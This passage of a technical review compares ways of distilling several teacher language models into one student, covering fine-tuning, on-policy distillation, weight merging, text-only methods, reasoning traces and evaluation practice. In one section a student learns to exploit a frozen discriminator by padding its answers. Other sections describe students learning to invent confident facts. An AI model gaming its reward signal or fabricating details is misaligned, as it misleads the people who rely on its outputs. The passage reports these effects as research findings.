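|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | Maths, programming, instructions | 25.7 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
| SKD | School maths | 18.7 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 25.1 |
| TCOD | Household agent | 28.8 | 63.1 | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| ReOPD | Competition maths with a Python tool | 45.0 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.7 |

The largest gap shrank from 34.3 points to 2.8. Much of the change may have come from training the student on every action in an episode, as Xie and colleagues did, because the default software in that study trains it only on the last message. The SKD code included the question's tokens in the fine-tuning loss and used the same learning rate for both methods.

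The re-runs have their own weaknesses. In three of the four, the researchers tuned on the same benchmarks they report. In some, fine-tuning also used new data, so it's impossible to say how much each fix contributed. On-policy training stayed slightly ahead in all four, and it still led by 2.6 points on Open-MOPD's instruction-following tests.

### Larger teachers

The methods stopped being equivalent when Xie and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter student teachers with 8 billion parameters.

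| Mixture and method | Recovery, 1.7B teachers | Recovery, 8B teachers | Change elsewhere, 1.7B teachers | Change elsewhere, 8B teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths mixture, fine-tuning | 94.7% | 92.5% | −6.3 | −9.2 |
| Maths mixture, MOPD | 96.9% | 77.4% | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Agent mixture, fine-tuning | 98.3% | 99.3% | −5.4 | −14.8 |
| Agent mixture, MOPD | 96.8% | 73.3% | −2.1 | −3.3 |

On the agent tasks, fine-tuning passed on nearly all of the larger teachers' gains, but the student lost almost 15 points on average in maths, general knowledge and instruction following. MOPD preserved those abilities but passed on much less of the gains. The loss from fine-tuning might be acceptable in a shopping agent, but it would badly damage a general assistant.

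The student could learn more from the larger teachers even when recovery was lower, because there was more to learn from them. On AIME 2024, the student trained with MOPD scored 19.4 with the small teachers and 31.7 with the large ones. The student trained by fine-tuning scored 18.6 and 38.0, respectively.

A likely explanation is that fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce text it would never have written, which changes it a lot, for better and worse. On-policy training works from text the student already writes, so it changes the student less. The experiment covers only one student, and all the models are from the Qwen3 family.

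### The case for on-policy training

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use MOPD, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash rely on fine-tuning. These uses of MOPD show that it works at the largest scale, but developers' reports seldom compare it with a well-tuned alternative. An academic comparison by members of the MiMo team favours MOPD. Xie and colleagues object that the comparison plots accuracy against training steps, which hides how much more compute each on-policy step takes, and that it is unclear how thoroughly each baseline was tuned.

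Reflection had an agentic expert, for reasoning and agentic work, and an alignment expert, for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It first fine-tuned the student on both experts' training data and on responses the experts had written. After this stage, the student did not match both experts, so the company added MOPD. The agentic expert scored all responses to maths and programming tasks, and the alignment expert scored all responses to safety tasks. Each had an equal chance of scoring a response to an instruction-following task.

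The finished student scored 67.1 on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where the agentic expert scored 62.2, and 40.2 on DeepSWE, where the expert scored 43.4. On the instruction-following test IFBench, the student scored 79.3 and the alignment expert scored 77.3. The report doesn't give scores for the student after fine-tuning alone, so it's unclear how much MOPD added.

Reflection also checked for what it calls split-braining, where the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on cues in the prompt. In theory, a student trained on a mixture should switch this way. Performance did not drop significantly when the researchers hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. However, the models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment expert's behaviour.

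The strongest evidence against relying on fine-tuning comes from Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*. They argue that studies like Xie's use teachers that have barely changed from the shared checkpoint, which makes them easy to combine. Their own six teachers went through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. At some positions, the teachers' likely next tokens differed considerably from those of the 35-billion-parameter student.

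| Method | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 70.10 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Best weight merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, an earlier improved version | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Six teachers, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are, because the teachers had improved on the student by only 3.6 points. Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because Liang and colleagues gave it the same learning rate as on-policy training, 10⁻⁶, whereas the best rates for fine-tuning in Xie's study were 2 to 20 times as high. A larger model may need a lower rate, so better tuning might not have closed the gap, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would have.

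Both studies found that plain MOPD transfers less when teacher and student differ a lot. Liang and colleagues fixed this mainly in four ways, and measured how much recovery fell from 91.3% when they removed each one:

- The student starts from the average of its own weights and those of all six teachers, which brings its likely tokens closer to theirs. Starting from the original student instead costs 19.9 percentage points.
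- Each teacher's training questions are ones that it gets right and the original student gets wrong. Random questions cost 13.9 points.
- Every teacher has the same total weight in the loss. Averaging over all tokens costs 30.6 points.
- A frozen copy of the starting model acts as an extra teacher, on questions the original student could already answer. Leaving it out costs 30.5 points.

A short final round of training on the weakest skill raised recovery to 97.0%.

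The third fix matters for fine-tuning too. In this study, responses to general reasoning questions averaged 5,500 tokens and responses to perception questions 1,100. If there were equal numbers of each and the loss were averaged over all tokens, general reasoning would have five times as much influence. The same imbalance can occur when a developer pools responses from unrelated teachers, since some write traces several times as long as others. The developer can prevent it by averaging the loss within each response, then across each teacher's responses, then across teachers. Reflection averaged over all tokens and still got good results, perhaps because it had only two teachers and had already fine-tuned the student on their responses.

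### Merging the weights instead

When all the teachers come from one checkpoint, a developer can combine them without training:

merged weights = checkpoint + c₁ × (teacher 1 − checkpoint) + c₂ × (teacher 2 − checkpoint) + …

The subtraction isolates what each teacher's training changed, and the coefficients set how much of each change to keep. Computing the result takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing the coefficients requires testing many candidates on GPUs.

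In Xie and colleagues' experiments, merging recovered 99.0% on average for the 8-billion-parameter student but only 87.3% for the smallest. It recovered more on the mixture of different skills (96.6%) than on the three agent tasks (87.9%), where the teachers' changes were more likely to interfere with each other. Merging can also fail abruptly. For the smallest student, raising all three coefficients from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered maths recovery on the validation questions from 46% to −101%, leaving the merged model about 30 points worse at maths than the checkpoint.

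Merging takes so little compute that it is worth trying first when the teachers are related, if only as a starting point for further training. Unrelated teachers can't be merged because their weights don't correspond to each other.

### How much of this applies to unrelated teachers

Neither study tested teachers from different developers, which Liang and colleagues leave to future work. In both studies, the teachers share the student's vocabulary, and each handles its own kind of question, so their responses rarely conflict. A student that starts from the same checkpoint as its teachers also has the same architecture, so it can in principle copy any one of them exactly. None of these conditions holds for a Llama student learning from DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, for example.

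Fine-tuning on responses from unrelated teachers should still need its own learning rate. It also remains inexpensive, because recorded text can be reused whichever model wrote it. The finding that fine-tuning causes little forgetting probably doesn't hold. Training on responses from a larger teacher in the same family lowered the student's performance on other tasks by almost 15 points, and text from an unrelated model may be even less familiar to the student. A developer who uses unrelated teachers should test the student's other abilities throughout training and mix in examples that preserve them.

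### On-policy training with text alone

A closed teacher can respond to the student's text, even though it can't supply probabilities for that text. Several recent methods use these responses to train the student, all through some form of reinforcement learning or corrected examples. They differ mainly in what the teacher provides.

The method in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* uses only the teacher's recorded answers. The researchers train a second model, the discriminator, to give the teacher's response a higher score than the student's, with the loss

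− log σ(score of the teacher's response − score of the student's response)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The student then learns to raise its own score, while the discriminator keeps training on its latest responses. The continual updating is essential. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

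With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 50.0 on everyday chat requests before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after training with the discriminator. On Dolly, a set of requests unlike the training data, fine-tuning lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while training with the discriminator raised it to 50.4. GPT-4o did the scoring, but human judges also preferred training with the discriminator in most comparisons.

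Resembling the teacher is less useful in maths, where an answer can look right and be wrong. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, have the teacher write a marking scheme instead. For each question:

1. The teacher writes four answers, and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher compares the two sets and lists 4 to 12 criteria, each with a weight. In one example, factorising an expression correctly was worth 4 and having a coherent argument was worth 5.
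3. The teacher marks each of the student's answers against the criteria without knowing who wrote it. An answer that satisfies criteria worth 17 out of 22 gets a reward of 0.77.
4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the answers with above-average rewards.

The researchers compared this with ordinary on-policy distillation, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. The student's average score over four maths competitions was 15.6 before training, 17.3 after fine-tuning, 32.8 after learning from the teacher's probabilities and 45.9 after training with the marking scheme. The teacher averaged 56.5.

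Text can be more useful than full probabilities. Hong and colleagues found that the marks ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The probabilities were often higher for fluent but wrong reasoning than for correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style.

Much of the benefit may come from having a strong model mark the student's work rather than from the teacher's answers. With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the full method raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2 to 65.0. Criteria written from the question alone gave 60.8, and asking the teacher for a single overall mark gave 62.5. Using one teacher answer instead of four lowered the score to 47.1, perhaps because the criteria then penalised other valid solutions. The paper calls this last comparison a test of "multi-teacher" coverage,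 but all four answers come from the same teacher. Answers from several teachers might give broader criteria, and this would be easy to test.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, use the teacher's written comments. The student answers each question several times, and a program checks the answers. For each wrong one, Gemini 3.6 Flash finds the error and writes a comment that doesn't reveal the solution. The student then recalculates the probability of every token it wrote, this time with the comment in view. If a token near the error becomes clearly less likely, it receives a larger penalty:

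penalty = ordinary penalty × (1 + λ × d / κ)

Here d is the fall in the token's log-probability, capped at κ, and λ sets the largest possible increase. The teacher can therefore influence individual tokens without supplying probabilities. The method also revises its instructions to the teacher during training, and keeps a revision only if the resulting comments help the current student correct more of its mistakes.

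The table shows average scores on six maths competitions.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 16.53 | 16.43 |
| Fine-tuning on recorded responses | 8.03 | 16.50 | 16.60 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 15.78 | 35.69 | 32.79 |
| Hong and colleagues' marking scheme | 22.64 | 38.08 | 45.15 |
| Zhu and colleagues' comments | 24.97 | 40.44 | 46.89 |

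Reinforcement learning without a teacher accounts for much of the improvement, and for most of it in the 4-billion-parameter student. In programming, it beat the marking scheme for all three students, and the comments added only another 1.1 to 1.5 points.

Fine-tuning's near-zero gain is difficult to reconcile with the result for OpenThinker3-7B, which gained 31 points by fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. The students here answered without a long trace, and the recorded responses may also have been short. These results therefore don't show that text-only on-policy training is better than fine-tuning on full reasoning traces from open models. Text-only training is more likely to be used with closed teachers that hide their reasoning, although their owners' bans on building competing models would presumably also cover the teachers' comments and marks.

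The comments also cost money. Zhu and colleagues used 187 million teacher tokens, about half of them input, to train the smallest student on maths. A developer would pay for most of these again in every new run.

For agents, the teacher can correct the student's work directly. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, a student first imitates a closed teacher's successful web sessions, then attempts the tasks itself. The teacher finds the first mistake in each failed session and rewrites the student's reasoning and actions from that point on. Raw corrections suit the student poorly because most of the loss falls on the teacher's unfamiliar wording, and only a few percent on the actions that fix the problem. The teacher therefore copies the student's writing style, and training gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely. The resulting students score about 5.5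 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or ordinary corrections.

In *GrayKD*, Lim, Kim and colleagues instead try to reconstruct the missing probabilities. They add a small module that lets the student read GPT-4o-mini's explanations of an answer, then train the student to give the same probabilities without the explanations as it does with them. A 360-million-parameter student trained this way scored 27.6 for word overlap with reference answers, compared with 23.6 after fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Using the same explanation three times instead of three different ones lowered the score to 26.5. The student is tiny and word overlap is a crude measure, so it's too early to say whether this works for a modern model.

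None of these experiments combined unrelated teachers. MT-SDPO used several teachers and collected comments from those that answered correctly, but the teachers all came from the same model.

For a developer with several unrelated teachers, plain fine-tuning is the sensible first stage, and it needs a search over at least five learning rates. A text-only on-policy stage can follow if the answers are checkable or the teacher can grade them reliably. In the experiments with the discriminator, skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score on chat requests from 50.8 to 49.7, only slightly above the 49.2 from fine-tuning alone.

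## What imitation transfers and what it does not

Fine-tuning reliably makes a student write like its teachers. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how much of the teachers' knowledge and skill the student also acquires.

### The warning of 2023

When Alpaca and similar models appeared, many developers believed these models had nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, most of which people had already posted online. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

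But on tests with known answers, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than before training, and sometimes worse, no matter how much ChatGPT text they were trained on. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia; ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
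| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The narrow dataset helped, but 6,000 examples can't contain many of the facts in the test. Most of the gain probably came from the model learning to state briefly what it already knew. The test also requires an exact match with a short answer, so part of the drop after broad training may come from wordier answers rather than forgotten facts.

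The style transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after the most training. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after. The crowd workers had apparently rewarded confident, tidy answers without noticing the errors in them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help far more than additional imitation data.

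### What reasoning traces changed

The R1 distilled models of January 2025 showed that a student model could gain a lot of skill from text alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning. The table compares four of the six with R1 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
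|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at maths but was far behind it in science and programming. Its science score was not much better than the 25 expected from random guessing. This fits the 2023 finding about knowledge, since a small model can store fewer facts and the same training data can't make up for that.

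Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) needed far less data in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They had R1 answer the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023, kept every response, including the roughly 15% that were wrong, and fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on them. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.8 to 61.2. Even at 15,000 tokens per response, this dataset would be less than a tenth the size of the largest one from 2023, so the amount of text can't explain the difference in results. The base model was much stronger, and the text contained the reasoning behind each answer.

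The student also improved from 34.9 to 60.0 on GPQA Diamond, although it had trained only on maths problems. Those problems contain almost no chemistry or biology, so it must already have known most of the relevant facts and learned to use them better. Part of the gain may simply come from learning to answer in an orderly way, which an untuned base model often fails to do.

Hu and colleagues then checked whether the student had merely copied R1's mannerisms. It used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" about as often as R1 did, while the base model rarely used them. When they blocked these words, the student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2 to 50.3, so it kept three quarters of its gain. The test is imperfect because the blocked words included "but" and "me", which any writer needs, and the student sometimes expressed the same doubts in Chinese instead. Still, a student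 that had learned only the mannerisms should have lost nearly all of its gain.

So the 2023 paper's conclusion about reasoning was too pessimistic. Its claim about base models has held up better, because 920 examples can hardly create mathematical ability. They more likely brought out ability that Qwen2.5 had gained from its original training.

### How a teacher's quality passes on

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, July 2026) is a small study of how far differences between teachers carry over to their students. Chaganti trained Qwen3-0.6B to turn a news article into a short summary and a set of labels. One teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the other was Meta's ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both teachers processed the same 401 articles, and the students trained only on the final outputs, without any reasoning. Three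 judge models scored the summaries of 93 new articles on eight yes-or-no checks.

| | R1-distilled Llama | Ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own summaries | 88.6 | 68.8 |
| Its students' summaries, average of three training runs | 75.1 | 56.9 |

The untrained student scored 56.3. The teachers' scores differed by 20 points and their students' scores by 18, and the weaker teacher's students improved on the untrained model by less than a point. Chaganti attributes the difference to the first teacher's ability to reason. But the two teachers also differ in their training data, so it is safer to conclude only that better summaries produced better students.

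The stronger teacher's students improved much more on some skills than on others. They closed 92% of the gap between the untrained model and the teacher on keeping to the right length, 60% on drawing a specific lesson from the article, and 12% on faithfulness, which means saying only what the article supports. Both teachers' summaries were faithful 96% of the time. The untrained model's were faithful 70% of the time, and training raised this to 73% for the stronger teacher's students and 78% for the other teacher's. The pattern was the same in 2023, although here the facts were in the article and the student only had to stick to them.

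Adding two or three examples to the untrained model's prompt raised its overall score to 70.2 and its faithfulness to 83%. For a narrow task like this one, a developer should try that before paying for distillation.

A third student came from a commercial service that used a larger teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, and generated extra training data. This student assigned labels better than the others but scored 71.0 on summaries. A developer could therefore take summaries from one teacher and labels from another. Chaganti suggests using different finished models for the two tasks but did not train one student on both teachers' outputs.

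### Confident guesses

Training on a teacher's correct answers can teach a student to make things up. Suppose a teacher can give the birth years of 1,000 obscure composers, the student can give only 300 of them, and every training response states a year. At first, the student can't predict the year for the other 700 composers. If 50 years are equally plausible, the lowest average loss it can reach is −log(1/50) = 3.91 (treating the year as one token), which it gets by giving each year a probability of 2%. No response contains "I don't know", so any probability given to those words raises the loss. With enough repetition, the student may memorise the 700 years. But when a user asks about a composer who wasn't in the data, it will still name a year, and that year will be wrong about 98% of the time.

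Gudibande and colleagues warned of this in 2023, drawing on earlier remarks by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and his co-authors ran a controlled test. They fine-tuned a Google model on sets of factual questions, varying the share of answers that were new to it. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before. Stopping the training early reduced these mistakes.

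A more recent example comes from Chaganti's study, in which 22 of the 93 test articles were short excerpts with little detail. The stronger teacher's students summarized these faithfully 55% of the time, compared with 64% for the untrained model. On the longer articles, the students did better than the untrained model, 79% to 72%. In one summary of a short article, a student described a subject's presidency as an "Obama-style conflict", which the article never mentioned. The teacher's summaries are full of specifics, so a student that has learned to include specifics may invent them when the article has none. The students of the ordinary Llama, whose summaries were vaguer, were faithful on 74% of the short articles. The difference between 55% and 64% is only two articles, so this is weak evidence.

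Using several teachers could make the problem worse, because their pooled answers may contain more facts that are new to the student than one teacher's answers would. As a precaution, the developer can ask the student each factual question several times before training. If it never answers correctly, the developer can put a source text in the prompt or leave the question out of the training data. Leaving out every such question would also remove anything new that the student might have learned.

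### Errors that compound

If a student completes each step of a task correctly with probability r, and no mistake can be repaired, it completes all n steps with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When a student model is trained on recorded text, one mistake can make the next more likely, because the recordings may not show how to recover. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a 100-step task would then contain about 5 wrong steps on average, instead of 0.1 if each mistake stayed isolated. The expected number of wrong steps in this worst case grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

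For long reasoning, these formulas greatly underestimate the chance of success. Hu and colleagues' student wrote about 14,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and was right 61% of the time. If even one token in 1,000 had contained a fatal error, its chance of finishing without one would have been less than one in a million. Its errors must therefore be rarer than that or mostly repairable. R1's traces contain many false starts and corrections, and by GPT-4o's count the student questioned or checked its own reasoning 7.6 times per response. If a student is 99.9% reliable at each step, repairing 90% of its errors raises that to 99.99%, and raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 90%. This also helps explain why deleting the self-corrections from traces halved the student's score in the OpenThoughts experiments.

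Agents can learn to recover from mistakes in the same way if the teachers make and fix some in their successful episodes. In Xie and colleagues' agent tasks, students trained only on recorded episodes did about as well as those that practised on their own attempts. It is less clear whether this would hold for a task of several thousand steps, where even rare mistakes add up.

Small students sometimes fail to stop writing. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) limited each response to 8,192 tokens. Students trained on full traces hit this limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions, and some of those responses might have ended properly with more room. But a 0.8-billion-parameter student trained on shortened traces also hit the limit on 23.1% of questions, although its typical response was short, so long reasoning alone can't explain those failures.

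### What traces add to bare answers

Griot and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of distillation comes from the reasoning. Two large teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-OSS-120B, each wrote about 283,000 reasoning traces that ended in the right answer. Two other models then shortened the traces to 9–21% of their original length. The questions covered maths, science, common sense and medicine, and more than 60% of the training questions were medical. The table shows the percentage of test questions that students answered correctly after training on the Qwen teacher's data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

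| Student | Answers only | Traces shortened by Ministral-14B | Traces shortened by Llama-70B | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.1 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 86.2 |

Students trained on full traces scored 7 to 14 points higher than students trained on answers alone. They also scored higher in every other combination of teacher, student and training method. When the researchers trained all the weights, two of the three students trained on answers alone almost never stopped writing, and the third wrote only two tokens per response. Their very low scores reflect those failures more than the value of training on answers alone.

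Shortening the traces lowered these students' scores by 2 to 5 points and cut the training text by more than 80%, which may be worthwhile where speed matters. The drop is far smaller than Yun and colleagues saw with merged traces, but most of the questions here were multiple choice and needed less reasoning than a competition problem.

The Qwen teacher's traces averaged several thousand characters, so students trained on them wrote longer responses. To check whether rewriting the traces to be shorter helped only because there was less text to learn, Griot and colleagues cut the full traces off at the same length. For the smaller students, this usually worked worse than rewriting, so the steps lost by cutting do matter.

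### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

Training a student model on answers alone can raise its score on the training task while making it worse at related ones. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They tested it on two similar datasets, 2Wiki and HotpotQA, and on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

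| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Traces chosen by rank-surprisal ratio | 56.8 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| ReDiST, the researchers' method | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

A developer who tested only on MuSiQue would have chosen to train on bare answers, which led to a score almost 14 points higher than training on the student's own traces. On the other three tests, training on the student's own traces led to higher scores.

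ReDiST starts from the student's own attempts. A second model revises them against the passages and, if the attempt failed, also sees the right answer. A frozen copy of the student then reads the question, the passages and each version of the trace. The method keeps the version that makes the copy most confident of the right answer. The loss also gives the answer extra weight:

loss = (1 − α) × average loss over all tokens + α × average loss over the answer's tokens

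If a trace has 300 tokens, the answer has 3, and every token has the same loss, the answer would normally account for 1% of the total loss. With α at 0.15, the usual setting in the experiments, it accounts for about 16%. The advantage over the other methods therefore comes partly from this weighting and not only from better traces.

Even ReDiST's gains shrink as the tests become less like the training data, from 24 points on MuSiQue to 17 on 2Wiki, 13 on HotpotQA and less than 2 on QuALITY. Training on the traces chosen by the rank-surprisal ratio lowered the QuALITY score by almost 5 points. These figures suggest that students learn a way of working that helps with similar questions but helps much less when the task changes form. The pattern has exceptions, at least for a base model that has not yet learned to reason at length. One such model gained 25 points in science after Hu and colleagues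 trained it on maths.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 after fine-tuning on R1's responses. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives the averages over four tests as 58.45 and 71.55. It compares them with Mistral's results for a 24-billion-parameter model, which averaged 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone and 60.71 after distillation. Distillation gave the higher average in both comparisons, by 13.10 and 1.80 points, but it depended on a teacher that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning.

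A higher score can mean that a model solves new problems or that it solves the same problems more often. Researchers separate the two by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that a model solves 1% of the time adds almost nothing to its average score, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Average score and pass@256 can therefore move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of three problems half the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on two of them but lowers it to 0.3% on the third, its average score rises from 50% to 60% while its pass@256 falls from 100% to about 85%.

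Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models on maths, programming and visual problems when each had one attempt, but that the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, however, stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing abilities more reliable, while distillation had added new ones.

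Lucky guesses inflate scores at high k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one sound solution.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) studied what distillation adds by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two students built from it. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from R1. Kim and colleagues trained the other on QwQ-32B's correct solutions, using only problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. This second student could therefore learn a better way of reasoning but, they argue, no new knowledge.

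With 256 attempts per problem on AIME 2025, DeepSeek's student solved 70.0% of the problems and the base model 56.7%, a difference of four problems. Kim and colleagues' own student scored 68% on MATH500 with one attempt, compared with the base model's 60%, but lost this lead as the number of attempts grew. Of the 18 problems that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, their student could no longer solve 7, while DeepSeek's student could no longer solve 2. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation lets a student solve a wider range of problems only if it brings new knowledge.

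Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because their own student trained on at most 30,000 solutions, all to easier problems. The amount or difficulty of the data could also explain the difference.

Another of their results complicates the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on correct answers from a version trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. Both sets of answers were correct, so reinforcement learning had produced solutions that were better to learn from.

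The strongest reply to Yue's group came from NVIDIA later in 2025. In its ProRL experiments, a small model trained for much longer and on more varied tasks learned to solve some problems that its starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The early findings therefore apply to fairly short training of models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they are not evidence of a limit on what the much larger runs of 2026 can achieve. For a developer with a small student and a strong teacher, distillation is still the cheaper way to start. Hu and colleagues expect it to also make later reinforcement learning more effective, because the student then tries a wider range of approaches.

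### How to test a student

A single score on a small test can be misleading. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists 25 repeated runs of the same R1-distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. The scores ranged from 60.0 to 80.0, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of k, so averaging 16 runs reduces it to about 1.5 points. More runs can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 problems, so after many runs, adding a second test is more useful than repeating the first.

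Results also vary between training runs. In Chaganti's study, three students with the same teacher and data, differing only in their random seed, averaged 46.9%, 54.6% and 64.5% on the labels. With differences this large, a developer who trains only one student per teacher could easily pick the wrong teacher.

The test questions should come from three places:

- *The same sources as the training data.* These questions show whether the student learned the task at all.
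- *Material newer than the student and all its teachers.* A score that falls sharply here suggests that some model in the chain had already seen the older questions, though the new ones may also just be harder.
- *Tasks the training data didn't cover.* These should include some that the untrained student does well, because a loss is as important as a gain. At least one should have a different form, as QuALITY did for the students trained on MuSiQue.

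Besides the usual baseline, each evaluation should also include the untrained student with a few examples in its prompt. If the compute budget allows many attempts per question, comparing pass@1 with pass@k shows whether the student solves more problems or only the same ones more reliably.

For open-ended answers, the ratings have to separate style from correctness, because the 2023 crowd workers evidently did not. A developer can do this as follows:

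1. Remove the models' names and shuffle the answers, so that raters can't tell which model wrote which.

2. Have raters check correctness first, claim by claim, against a source or a reference answer. They should know the subject or have time to look things up. Only afterwards should they say which answer they prefer.

3. Replace overall marks with specific yes-or-no questions, such as whether every statement has support in the source. Report each one separately, since the average can hide a drop in faithfulness.

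4. If models do the rating, use several from families unrelated to the teachers and the student, and give them the whole source. When Chaganti's judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of each article, they marked true statements as invented.

5. Slip in some answers that are certainly wrong. Chaganti paired 30 summaries with the wrong articles, and the judges accepted none of them. Subtler errors, such as one changed date in a good summary, make a harder and more useful check.

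6. Add questions that have no answer, for example about people who don't exist, and count how often the student invents one. Comparing the result with the untrained student's shows whether the teachers' confidence has taught it to guess.

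## Habits and hidden traits the student takes from its teachers

The student picks up its teachers' habits and some of their conduct, occasionally from text that shows no sign of either. Tests of correctness don't measure everything the student learns.

### Visible habits

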